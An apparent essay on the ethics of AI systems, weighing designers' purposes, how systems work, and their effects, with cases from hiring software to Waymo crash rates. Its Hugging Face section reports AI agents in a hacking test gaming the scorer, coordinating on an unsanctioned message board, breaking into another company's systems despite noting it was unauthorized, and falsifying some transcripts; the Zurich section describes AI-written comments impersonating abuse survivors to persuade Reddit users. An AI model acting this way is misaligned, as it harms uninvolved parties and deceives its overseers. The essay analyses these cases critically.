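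Thomson believes that people confuse whether an act is permissible with whether the person who does it is bad. Her example is a doctor whose dying patient wants a painkiller that will relieve his agony but also kill him. The doctor dislikes the patient and relishes the thought of his death. That is a serious moral fault, but it doesn't follow that the patient should have to wait for a doctor with better motives.

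T. M. Scanlon explains the confusion in more detail in his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*. People use moral principles in advance, to decide what to do, and afterwards, to criticise how somebody decided. In advance, the relevant principle is that only a military objective can justify a deadly raid in war. Terror bombing is wrong because frightening the public is not a military objective. Afterwards, critics rightly say that the commander reasoned badly by counting the terror as a justification, but they then mistakenly think that his bad reasoning made the raid wrong. Scanlon concludes that a raid that destroys a munitions plant and also demoralises the country is permissible exactly when it would be permissible for the sake of destroying the plant alone.

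If this is correct, Alder's program and Birch's are either both permissible or both impermissible, depending on whether lower turnover justifies the rule. If it does, Alder's designers did a permissible thing for a vile reason. If it does not, Birch's regret does not make its program permissible. Scanlon's view in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) still allows him to condemn Alder more severely, because he separates the permissibility of an act from its meaning, the significance that a person's reasons for acting have for others. Gibbard, in *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, illustrates the difference with a tyrant who does what morality demands by sparing an innocent man from torture, but does it purely for the publicity and not for the reasons that make it required.

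Scanlon allows that intentions sometimes matter indirectly. A man who confides in a friend has a complaint if the friend is secretly planning to turn his troubles into a comic novel, because he would not have confided had he known. Job applicants are in a similar position, because they give Alder their addresses on the understanding that it is looking for someone to do the job. Scanlon suspects that many such understandings could be restated without mentioning intentions, but this one is difficult to restate that way, since the applicants care about what the firm is using their addresses for. So Alder may wrong them in a way that Birch does not, even by the critics' standards.

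Defenders of the doctrine reply that it never required people to examine their own intentions. McMahan argues that the terror bomber already knows why he wants to drop the bombs and may want to know whether he is allowed to do it for that reason. Thomson herself agrees that the reason cannot justify killing children. Scanlon objects that people cannot choose what to see as a reason, so morality cannot require them to act for a good one. McMahan answers that it requires only that they not act for wrongful reasons. Someone who refrains from theft only for fear of prison is not admirable, but does nothing wrong. People can also deliberate, decide that a reason is unacceptable and stop acting on it, as Alder's designers could have done.

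The defenders have a harder time explaining why purpose should matter to the victims. Frances Kamm points out that the children die in either raid, and denies that they have a right to be killed only for the proper reason. Similarly, a rejected applicant might have no complaint about Alder that she would not also have about Birch. McMahan replies with a case in which a murderer is about to kill an innocent man. You could stop the murderer only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of your bones, so you are allowed not to. Instead, you accept the broken bones and shoot the victim yourself so that surgeons can use his organs. He is no worse off than if you had stood by, yet he seems to have had a right that you not kill him. If people can have rights that depend on who does the harm, even when the outcome is the same, they may also have rights against intended harm. The case doesn't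 prove that they do, but it challenges Kamm and Thomson, who both accept that killing is often worse than letting die.

FitzPatrick (2003) argues in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility* that Thomson's objection rests on a misunderstanding of the role of intention in the doctrine. He reformulates the doctrine by distinguishing types of act from particular acts, so that it avoids the absurd results she describes.

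Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen disputes the claim that people confuse a bad act with a bad agent. Wołk (2025), in *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, recounts his two cases. One pilot ignores a chance of personal profit and bombs civilians because he believes it will end the war and reduce total civilian deaths. Another bombs a munitions factory purely for money and doesn't care about the civilians nearby. If the doctrine appealed to people only because they dislike the agent, they should object more to the greedy pilot's raid, but its defenders object more to the bombing of civilians. Wołk sides with Scanlon overall, but concludes that Scanlon's criticism applies only to an absolutist doctrine, in which intention alone settles whether an act is permissible. The usual version has other conditions too, as Birch's case shows.

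The critics are more persuasive about whether a program should run, because anyone deciding that needs to know what the rule achieves and whom it shuts out. McMahan comes close to agreeing about third parties. He thinks a commander may send a skilled terror bomber instead of an incompetent tactical one, because preventing someone's bad intention matters little compared with the success of a justified mission. By the same reasoning, an employer would have little moral reason to prefer Birch's program to Alder's if the two always gave identical results.

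Alder and Birch would act differently if circumstances changed. Suppose new flats go up near the workplace and many members of the minority move in. Birch keeps its rule, and they get jobs. Alder's designers start looking for another rule to keep them out. Purposes therefore matter to anyone who has to predict what designers will do, and Thomson could accept this without giving up her view of permissibility.

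### Finding the purpose of a company

Alder's designers shared a single aim, which the example stipulates. In a real company, engineers, sales staff and investors may want different things from the same product, and the public sees only a mission statement. Courts face this problem when a discrimination claim requires proof of intent. Software can make the problem worse. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023) note in *SHAPE* that common legal tests of intent may fail for algorithms that nobody can predict or understand.

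Stafford Beer, a management consultant who worked in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves, proposed ignoring mission statements. His best-known saying is that the purpose of a system is what it does. According to Wikipedia's article *The purpose of a system is what it does*, he used the saying in a 1979 book and called it a "basic dictum" in a 2001 address at the University of Valladolid, later published as *What is cybernetics?* (Beer, 2002). He thought the dictum was a better starting point than "the familiar attributions of good intention". Quality Digest quotes his view that a good observer will infer a system's purpose from its actions.

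In 2025 the writer Scott Alexander criticized the saying on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. If it were true, he wrote, the purpose of a cancer hospital would be to cure two-thirds of its patients, and the purpose of New York's buses would be to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. The hospital is trying to cure everyone and often fails, and the emissions are a side effect. The saying doesn't distinguish a system's purpose from its failures and side effects. When Alexander searched social media for examples, he found that the most common posts just praised the saying as a great insight. People who did apply it to a particular system nearly always named the worst thing the system does as its purpose.

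Many readers defended the saying, though they disagreed about what it meant. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (the title abbreviates Beer's phrase) reports that the most popular reading was that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, perhaps it is succeeding at a hidden purpose that matters more to those in charge. Alexander agrees that this is worth considering, but adds that the problem may instead be hard to solve, or the remedies may have drawbacks of their own.

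He also suggests testing claims about purpose by what they predict. A hospital trying to cure as many patients as it can will eventually adopt a cheap and easy improvement. If its purpose were to cure exactly 66%, it would welcome a plan to get a skilled doctor drinking again whenever its cure rate rose above that figure, but a real hospital would fire whoever suggested this.

In *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*, Reddy defends a weaker version of Beer's saying. He argues that individuals have goals and systems have purposes, and that anyone who equates the two has to say whose goals count. The founders may have wanted something different from the present managers, and an average of everybody's goals might be something nobody wants. Reddy thinks behaviour is good evidence of purpose when the results come from incentives the organisation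 could change, but poor evidence when they come from the difficulty of the task, as in treating cancer. If a civil service announces bold innovation but rewards caution, he would infer its purpose from its behaviour.

Reddy is right that a company's goals may conflict. But by "purpose" he means roughly the role a system plays and the outcomes it reliably produces, whether or not anyone wanted them. On that definition, excluding the minority could be the purpose of both Alder's program and Birch's. This definition may usefully describe what both programs do, but it removes the distinction between intended and merely foreseen effects, which the doctrine of double effect depends on. A system's behaviour is better treated as evidence of what people want.

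Failure to correct a known harm is stronger evidence that a company intends it when the correction would cost less. Suppose a company learns that its recommender produces filter bubbles. If a remedy is free and the managers still refuse it, they probably want the bubbles, or something that only the bubbles bring. If the remedy would cost a fifth of the company's revenue, their refusal shows that they care more about the revenue than about what users lose. That may be a serious fault and a failure of proportionality, but it differs from aiming at filter bubbles. If the engineers can find no remedy, the persistence of the bubbles is not evidence of anyone's aims, though the company still chooses to keep the recommender running.

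Leah Libresco Sargeant, one of Alexander's commenters, drew a similar test from double effect, asking whether the system would happily switch to a way of doing the good without the bad. In his reply on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagined a charity that could help the poor just as well without paying its chief executive. The board, the staff and the donors would make the change but the chief executive would not, so Alexander asked what the charity's purpose was. The charity may have no single purpose, but the test still works when applied to the people who can make a particular decision. Reddy similarly allows that one person's goals can determine a system's purpose if that person largely controls it. The Uber engineers who disabled their car's emergency brake no doubt wanted a safe car, but their decision is better evidence than any mission statement of how they ranked safety against a smooth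 ride.

Observers also bring their own bias to such evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Someone angry about filter bubbles may therefore think the designers intended them, even if the designers were only indifferent to them.

Van de Poel wanted to assess systems before anyone used them, and evidence from uncorrected failures also comes too late for that. People cannot see whether a company will correct a failure until the failure happens, and by then they can judge the system by the harm it has done.

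## The view that the way a system works counts in its own right

People can examine how a system works before anyone gets hurt. An inspector could find the phone-bill records in the appointment program before any clinic installed it, without asking what the firm intended or waiting to see which faults it corrects. Many people would object to the records at that point, and some would still object no matter how well the program performed.

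They claim that a system can wrong people by its means even when its purpose is good and nobody ends up worse off. Buying the phone-bill records, for example, would wrong the patients even if every one of them gained from the program. This goes further than double effect, under which harming people as a means is objectionable, because here the means harms nobody. But the claim requires only that the wrong count for something apart from the system's effects. The wrong need not be serious, and the lifts may outweigh it.

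### Grounds for objecting to a means

One reason for this view is respect for people's capacity to decide. The clinic might falsely text patients that it will strike them off if they miss another appointment. Even if more of them turn up and their health improves, the clinic has tricked them into coming when it could have given them a true reason. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, whose SHAPE framework collects reasons why influence may be unethical, cite philosophers who regard such disrespect for people's competence as degrading. On this view, the disrespect can be wrong even if it improves people's welfare.

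A second ground for this view is that people are entitled to a fair procedure. A judge who decides cases by tossing a coin will sometimes convict a guilty man. The verdict is correct, but the man was entitled to have somebody weigh the evidence. A program that refuses people benefits because of their surnames similarly denies a fair procedure to everyone it refuses, including those who would not have qualified anyway.

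People may also have a right to reasons. A claimant who is told only that she was "refused" cannot tell whether the program confused her with someone else. Much of the value of an explanation is that it lets people correct mistakes. But a claimant whom the program refused correctly may also want to know why, and the fact that knowing could not change the result would be a poor reason not to tell her.

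The last ground is other people's property and consent. If someone takes a neighbour's car without asking and returns it with a full tank, the neighbour is slightly better off but still has a complaint. She would have none if she had agreed to lend the car. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues suggest that consent distinguishes strenuous exercise from forced labour, although both may be equally tiring.

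### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

It can be hard to notice when a system that talks to people, or chooses what they see, fails to respect their capacity to decide. Any message that changes someone's mind influences them, and most influence is harmless, so Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues treat influence as acceptable unless it has some property that makes it wrong. They group these properties under secrecy, harm, agency, privacy and "exogeneity", which covers influence that serves someone else's interests or gives one group power over another. Most of the conditions that separate manipulation from persuasion fall under secrecy and agency, though they do not try to define manipulation.

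Someone who persuades another person offers her considerations that she can assess, and leaves the decision to her. Influence comes closer to manipulation when

- she doesn't know that someone is trying to influence her, or doesn't know how;
- she has not agreed to it, in a setting where people would expect to be asked;
- it bypasses her reasoning, for instance by burying relevant facts under irrelevant ones, repeating a claim until it feels true, or frightening her; or
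- she would find it hard to resist, as people do with flattery.

No single condition is enough. People argue at dinner without first giving formal consent, and a sad film can be hard to resist, but neither has to be manipulative. Secrecy may even be kind, as in the paper's example of a therapy robot that hides a stroke patient's true progress because this helps her recover. Secrecy can also concern only the means. People may know that a recommender works to keep them watching, but not that it does so by showing them videos that are gradually more sympathetic to a conspiracy theory.

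A useful test is whether the influence would still work if the person knew who was behind it, what they wanted and how they were doing it. A sound argument could still persuade someone who knew all this, but the clinic's false threat would no longer work. The test is not enough without the condition about reasoning, because a gambler may know exactly how a slot machine keeps him playing and still be unable to stop.

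Some philosophers doubt that a loss of agency is bad in itself. People often give up control to achieve something, as when they follow a recipe or study a fixed curriculum, so perhaps agency is valuable only as a means. But a cook chooses the recipe and can stop following it halfway through. Such examples suggest that people may give up control for their own ends, but they don't show that others may take it from them.

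### The affordance account

These objections concern what a system does to people. Michael Klenk's 2021 account of embodied values explains more generally how the way an artefact works could matter morally, whatever anyone intended. It relies on the idea of an affordance, an action that an artefact makes possible or easy for a given kind of user. The psychologist James Gibson coined the word for what an environment offers an animal. An affordance depends on the user as well as the object. For example, a knee-high surface affords sitting, but knee height is lower for a child than for an adult.

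Klenk holds that an artefact embodies a value if and only if it affords an ability to certain subjects in certain conditions, and there is reason to respond positively to that ability (for a positive value) or negatively (for a negative one). An assault rifle, for example, gives most adults the ability to kill easily. There is reason to oppose this, so the rifle embodies a negative value. The rifle would still afford killing if a 3D printer had made it on an uninhabited planet and nobody ever fired it, because anyone who found it and wanted to shoot could do so. Since affordances don't depend on actual use, Klenk rejects the neutralist's conclusion that value comes only from use. He allows that circumstances matter, and thinks a rifle in empty outer space would keep its affordance but plausibly lose its value.

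He compares affordances with dispositions such as truthfulness, which may be worth having for its own sake even in someone who has never been tempted to lie. The comparison fills a gap in his argument, which in outline moves from the claim that affordances depend on both an object and its context to the claim that properties of this kind are values. He defends the weaker claim that such properties can be *valuable*. That is enough for his purpose, although people still need moral judgement to decide which abilities they have reason to welcome.

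Klenk mainly objects that van de Poel and Kroes make values depend on designers' intentions, which are hard to discover. A carpenter may choose wood because it is cheap, local or pleasant to touch, and no one can tell which from the finished table. Design documents can help, but one maker may copy another's product exactly while wanting something different from it. Alder's and Birch's programs, for example, reject the same applicants, so an auditor with both programs but no access to the designers' emails could not tell which one embodied exclusion on van de Poel and Kroes's account. On Klenk's account both do, because both let employers shut out most of the minority.

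He also objects that an artefact's values could not change if they depended on a fixed history of intentions. People have used portable cassette players to listen to sermons, for instance, whatever the makers intended. Van de Poel can reply that a new, shared use counts as redesign. But redesign requires somebody to adopt the new purpose, whereas on Klenk's account an artefact's values can change simply because its users or circumstances change.

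Van de Poel's objection about the bread knife applies to Klenk's account, because it seems to imply that nearly everything embodies too many values. Klenk considers a comic film in which a murderer takes years to kill his victim with a spoon. He concedes that spoons afford killing, but only in absurd conditions. He therefore grades affordances by how many people would gain the ability, how likely they would be to succeed if they tried, and how normal the circumstances are. A rifle scores high on all three, while a spoon scores very low.

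The bread knife is a harder case than the spoon, because most adults could kill with one in an ordinary kitchen. The best reply is to accept that a bread knife embodies some danger, though less than a rifle does. People already treat it that way when they keep it from toddlers and prisoners. An object's having many values is a problem only for someone who wants a single verdict on it. If the values come in degrees, a designer can concentrate on the large ones and on those that a different design would change. For example, rounding the tip of a bread knife makes it harder to stab with, and it still cuts bread just as well.

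This reply depends on knowing which circumstances are normal, and Klenk admits that nobody can define them without making value judgements. He relies on people's practical interests to settle the question. Those interests usually can settle it for knives, which people have used for thousands of years, but the first users of a new AI system are still finding out what it makes easy.

The account also fits some systems better than others. Klenk says that an affordance makes an outcome more likely *provided that* someone aims at it. Nobody aims at a filter bubble, so he would have to fault the recommender for something that users do want, such as an endless supply of agreeable videos. Neither account helps much with the phone-bill records. The patients object that the firm took something of theirs, regardless of what the finished program lets a clinic do.

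### The Zurich experiment

Language models make it easy to write as someone else, and researchers at the University of Zurich used them to do this with people who did not know they were in a study. They chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. According to the University of Lausanne, the experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025 in more than 1,000 threads. Heise's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* reports that the group said it used 13 accounts.

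The purpose was protective. The group's own summary of the work, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), presents it as a large field experiment and begins with experts' warnings that malicious actors could use AI to manipulate public opinion.

 The group wanted to find out how persuasive language models are among people who are really arguing.

To do this, the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the researchers' defence that they had checked every comment for harm, that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that the topic mattered enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments.

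The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that 1,783 AI comments earned 137 deltas, or about one for every thirteen comments. This is weak evidence of how persuasive the comments were. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded* points out that the study had no controls for other bots, trolls, deleted posts or the way the forum's reward system works.

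An ethics committee at the university had reviewed the project in advance. According to Pursuit, the approved plan was to make arguments based on values. The researchers then began tailoring replies to guesses about each user's age, race, gender, politics and location, without seeking approval for the change. The university later told 404 Media that it was investigating how the researchers had conducted the study (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

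According to the forum's moderators, the university responded to their complaint by formally warning the principal investigator, but declined to block publication because it considered the insights important and the risks, such as trauma, minimal. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and threatened legal action. The researchers later apologised for the discomfort they had caused but maintained that they had acted in good faith. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they also decided not to publish the results and permanently stopped using the data. A spokeswoman told Swissinfo that the committee now intends to review such studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities beforehand.

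The university and the moderators gave different kinds of reasons. The university weighed what people might learn from the study against the harm it might do. A moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum gladly helps researchers who ask first but could not accept anyone manipulating its members. That complaint is about the manipulation itself, so more data on harm would not resolve it.

The experiment meets several of the conditions for manipulation. Users did not know that the commenters wanted to measure their reactions or that a program had guessed their race and politics. They had agreed to argue with other users, but not to take part in research. It is less clear whether the comments bypassed their reasoning, since many presumably contained real arguments. One reader of Retraction Watch asked why it should matter whether an AI wrote the comments if the words themselves had the effect.

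The source of a pure argument may not matter much, since a proof is equally good whoever or whatever produces it. But someone who writes "I am a sexual assault survivor" is offering testimony, and its value as evidence depends on whether it is true. A reader who gave that comment extra weight was reasoning well from false evidence, so thinking harder would not have protected her.

*How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the AI comments, argues that individual consent may be too narrow a standard, because such experiments can also harm a community and break its shared norms. The interviewee in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) compares the forum to a school, where researchers ask the administration before they start. The interviewee also thinks posing as a trauma therapist would probably have disqualified the study from the "low-risk"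 category.

The Zurich group's claim that it could not have done the study openly is only partly convincing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants gave informed consent and then talked to a human or an AI without being told which. That design still conceals something, but from people who have agreed to take part in research. It cannot show how people behave when they think nobody is studying them, so the Zurich group would have lost some realism by using it. The group decided on other people's behalf that the realism was worth the deception.

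### The Hugging Face incident

People chose the deceptive means in Zurich, but in July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI broke into another company's computers without anyone telling them to. Agents are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, partly to decide what safeguards the models needed. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a target program through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded.

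OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. But about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two staff of the research organisation METR and a colleague from Redwood Research. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained limited private data and gained access to several of Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

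The incident grew out of specification gaming, in which a system achieves the goal as stated but not what its designers intended. OpenAI calls this reward hacking and gives the example of a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. Its designers wanted it to race well but rewarded it for points, so it learned to keep collecting the same targets and never finished the race.

ExploitGym gave the agents an unusually strong reason to look for such a gap. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible. An agent can pass an impossible task only by getting the score some other way, and these agents rarely gave up. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93% were among the unsolved 198.

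Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the right flag without doing the task. But they had read the published description of the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they began looking for ways to fool the scorer. METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face came out of this effort and seemed to be aimed mainly at understanding the scorer rather than stealing answers.

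Earlier accounts had given a different motive. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. In August, OpenAI still described the search for solutions online as a primary driver, but agreed that reasoning about the scorer kept many agents going. The agents broke into another company to get round a check on how they had found the flag, but OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, and their scores did not improve.

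METR's evidence about motive is limited. It comes largely from what the agents wrote as they worked, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications by those agents. The investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They spent six days at OpenAI, and the company set the period they could examine and could redact unpublished information. Except where the report notes otherwise, METR says, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

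Neither purpose sounds sinister. OpenAI wanted to learn what its models could do, and the agents were trying to pass a test. A Hugging Face employee who helped to investigate told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test. It would still have a complaint even if the agents had looked around its servers and changed nothing, just as a householder can object to a burglar who takes nothing.

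The agents had some information about the boundary, which weakens the objection that the break-in was more like storm damage than trespass because nobody chose this means. While working on the attack, one agent wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized", and went on. Another declined to take part and described the activity as malicious, according to a passage quoted on LessWrong in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. People can disagree about whether such text reflects anything like a choice and still judge the process. If a system recognises a limit in writing and then ignores it to pass a test, its neighbours have reason to reject the way it works.

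The process also includes training, where people did make choices. OpenAI found that its agents increasingly probed outside their permitted bounds during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more likely to act this way during the test. The designers had not asked for a system that breaks into other companies, but they had rewarded habits that led in that direction.

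### Whether bad means matter only for their effects

Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, can condemn both cases without supposing that means matter in themselves. Secret bots make people stop trusting one another. Sara Gilbert, a Cornell researcher, asked on Bluesky whether r/ChangeMyView could still serve its mission if its members no longer believed they were talking to people. Agents that ignore boundaries for a test score may also do so when more is at stake, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". On this view, people learn rules against lying and trespass because breaking them usually does harm, and then feel that breaking them is wrong even in the rare case where it does none.

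This explains a great deal, and it is a good reason to worry about bad means even if they also matter in their own right. The two views disagree only when the bad effects are missing. Suppose nobody had ever discovered the Zurich experiment, the comments had contained only sensible advice, and the results had helped forums detect malicious bots. It seems a consequentialist would then have to say that the users have no complaint.

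The usual answer is that the researchers could not have known it would turn out so well. That is true, but it is a criticism of the risk they took. A woman who learned years later that the fellow survivor who wrote to her was a program might well be angry about the risk, but she would probably be angrier that someone had invented a rape victim to see whether she would change her mind.

A consequentialist can instead count deception itself as a bad effect, whether or not the person finds out. This gives the right answer in the woman's case, but it concedes most of the point, since the means now counts even when it leads to nothing further. The two views would still disagree in some cases, because if deception is just another bad effect to minimise, researchers should deceive one person whenever this would prevent two similar deceptions. Someone who objects to the means can say that the one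 person has a claim against the researchers not to be deceived, which other people's lies don't remove.

This view is more plausible if a bad means is treated as a reason against acting that a sufficiently important aim can outweigh, especially when no honest way of achieving that aim exists. The strict version, which never allows a bad means, is hard to believe. It would forbid both the therapy robot's kind deception and smashing a car window to save a child from the heat. A passer-by who breaks the window is right to do so because saving the child is important enough and there is no time to find the owner, but she still owes the owner an explanation.

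## The view that effects in actual use decide

The passer-by who breaks a car window to save a child from the heat acts rightly mainly because of what would otherwise happen to the child. Consequentialists think all moral judgements rest on consequences in this way. The patients at the double-booking clinic lose a morning whether the firm meant well, meant ill or never thought about them. Consequentialists still care about purpose and process, but only for what they cause or help to predict.

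On this view, everyone's gains and losses count, including those of people who had no part in designing, deploying or operating the system. The effects of doing nothing count too. If the firm withheld its program for fear of double-booking, patients without a car would go on missing their appointments at the clinic that would have offered them lifts. They would be as badly off as if somebody had taken the lifts away.

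### Actual and expected effects

The actual effects of a release are whatever it brings about. Its expected effects are the average of its possible effects, weighted by how likely each was on the evidence available beforehand. *How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which the two can differ. A tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people, and the official in charge can either save half of them for certain or try to evacuate everyone, with a 50% chance of success. If a failed evacuation saves nobody, the expected number of survivors is 5,000 either way, but the actual number after an attempted evacuation would be either 10,000 or zero.

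Someone who looks only at actual effects has to say that an official who gambled and won acted better than one who gambled and lost, although both made the same choice on the same evidence. Philosophers call this problem moral luck, because how people are judged morally seems to depend on things they could not control.

The problem also arises for machines. Suppose the towns of Elmford and Oakley buy identical driverless shuttles, whose software is slow at night to recognise anyone who steps out from between parked cars. One night in Elmford, the shuttle hits and kills a man who steps out this way. In Oakley, by chance, nobody steps out in front of the shuttle at night all year. The designers had the same purpose for both shuttles, the shuttles work in the same way and both towns follow the manual, but only Elmford's shuttle has killed somebody.

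The shuttles in Elmford and Oakley seem equally dangerous, even though a death made the outcome in Elmford worse. A consequentialist can accept both points by using actual effects to judge what happened and expected effects to judge the decision to release the shuttle, which was equally good or bad in both towns. The death is also evidence about the software, so it gives Oakley as strong a reason as Elmford to take its shuttle off the road. If Oakley kept running the shuttle because its own record was clean, it would be relying on luck.

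Expected effects have to include what reasonable tests would have shown. Otherwise a firm that never tested its shuttle at night could say it had no reason to expect a death.

### Adding up the uses

Most AI systems have many uses, and some help people while others hurt them. To find the expected value of a release, multiply each use's share of the total by the value of its effect, and add up the results:

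EV = Σ_i p_i v_i

Here p_i is the share of uses of kind i, and v_i is the average effect of one such use on everyone affected, compared with what would have happened without the system. The sum is the expected value per use.

Suppose 99.9% of a tool's uses save somebody a little trouble, worth +1 each, and the remaining 0.1% do serious harm, worth −2,000 each. Then

EV = (0.999 × 1) + (0.001 × −2,000) = 0.999 − 2 = −1.001

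A tool might do one unit of good in 999 of every 1,000 uses and an average of 2,000 units of harm in the remaining one. Over a million uses, it would do 999,000 units of good and two million units of harm, a net harm of about one unit per use. The tool would make the world worse even though its designer could correctly say that nearly everyone benefits.

The answer depends heavily on how often the rare harmful uses occur. If only 0.04% of uses were harmful, the total would be about +0.2, so the tool would do more good than harm. The two versions would be hard to tell apart in testing. Someone who tested the more dangerous one on 500 randomly drawn uses would have about a 61% chance of seeing no harmful use.

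The answer can also depend on what would have happened without the release. If people who wanted to do harm could easily have used another tool, most of the −2,000 would have occurred anyway, and the release would add much less harm than the sum implies. This claim needs evidence, though, because every maker of a dangerous tool could say that people would otherwise have used another one.

Some people will object to the method even when the numbers are right. If each harmful use were worth −500 instead, the total would be about +0.5, and a consequentialist who relied on it would favour release. But 999 people would have saved a little trouble while one suffered a serious harm. Adding up the effects treats gains and losses as interchangeable between people, and the person who was harmed may reasonably deny that other people's convenience made up for it. A consequentialist can give extra weight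 to severe harms or to people who are already badly off, but then has to defend the weights.

### One crash and a crash rate

Van de Poel warned that a single crash does not necessarily show that a self-driving car is unsafe. A consequentialist who relies on expected effects can agree, and ask whether such cars crash more or less often over a long distance than the drivers they replace. Smart Cities Dive reports a similar view from Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, that people should judge the cars by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video".

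Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit that The Drive describes as backed by the insurance industry, published a comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint, used crash reports that companies had to file with the federal government from July 2021 to December 2024.

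The reports include scrapes that ordinary drivers wouldn't report, so the researchers used each incident's description to judge whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars from several companies, they judged that 159 would or might have been reported. Waymo cars with no human driver accounted for 64 of these, in about 50 million miles. The researchers compared these with police-reported crashes by human drivers over about 222 billion miles in the same urban areas, excluding motorways.

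Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, covering 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. It uses human crash rates from the same areas and gives more weight to the places where Waymo's cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because people fail to report about a third of them. The method comes from papers by the company's researchers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues.

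| Outcome | Source | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes serious enough to report to police | Teoh and colleagues | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Crashes with an injury | Teoh and colleagues | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Crashes with any reported injury | Waymo | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | Waymo | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

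The two sources count injury crashes differently, so their rates differ by more than a factor of two, but their percentage reductions are almost the same. The sources are not fully independent, because the IIHS researchers had to use Waymo's own mileage figures. Companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), and Waymo's competitors do not volunteer theirs. Nobody can therefore calculate comparable rates for those competitors.

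These numbers also show that van de Poel's warning matters when there are few crashes to compare. One more crash would have raised Waymo's overall rate in the IIHS study only from 1.28 to 1.30. But its cars had just three crashes with cyclists, which put their rate 19% above that of human drivers, and one fewer would have put it about 21% below. In Austin, where Waymo's overall rate was slightly higher than the human one, the comparison rested on two crashes. Deaths are rarer still, and Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of fatal crashes alone.

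Even a single crash can reveal a lot if investigators find its cause. Once they knew that Uber's engineers had disabled their car's emergency brake, anyone could see without a crash rate that this setting would endanger other people crossing the road.

### What crash rates leave out

The average crash rate for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues therefore caution that a driverless car is not "safe" just because it crashes less often than humans do. It may still hit people whom a sober, attentive driver would have avoided. A consequentialist can reply that the cars share the road with people as they are, and that waiting for a perfect car also leads to deaths. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study that modelled this choice and found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years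 for much safer ones.

Rates per mile also don't account for how many miles people travel. At Waymo's reported rate, its cars could drive more than five times the human miles they replaced before they had more injury crashes in total. But if cheap robotaxis drew people off trains, the added car miles would offset some of the gain. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS study's 64 crashes were empty, which helps to explain why fewer people got hurt. That benefits the people who would otherwise have been inside, but it doesn't show that the cars drive better.

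Total harm can fall while some groups are harmed more. Suppose traffic seriously injures 100 people a year in a city, 80 in cars and 20 on foot. After robotaxis arrive, it injures 60, 25 in cars and 35 on foot. The total has fallen by 40%, but pedestrians, who may never have wanted the robotaxis, are in more danger. Waymo's figures show no such shift, since they put injury crashes with pedestrians 93% below the human rate. People could not know this from the overall rate, so a city that cares about pedestrians has to ask for the breakdown.

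### How people judge humans and machines

Public reaction to self-driving cars has depended more on individual crashes than on crash rates. Teoh and colleagues write that two notorious crashes, one involving an Uber car and one in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, were enough to shut down both companies' programmes. Hidalgo and colleagues tested whether people judge a machine differently from a human who does the same thing.

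The researchers recruited 5,904 people in the United States through an online platform and randomly assigned them to read stories about either a human or a machine. The stories were otherwise the same. Between 150 and 200 people rated each version on how harmful, intentional and morally wrong the action was, among other things.

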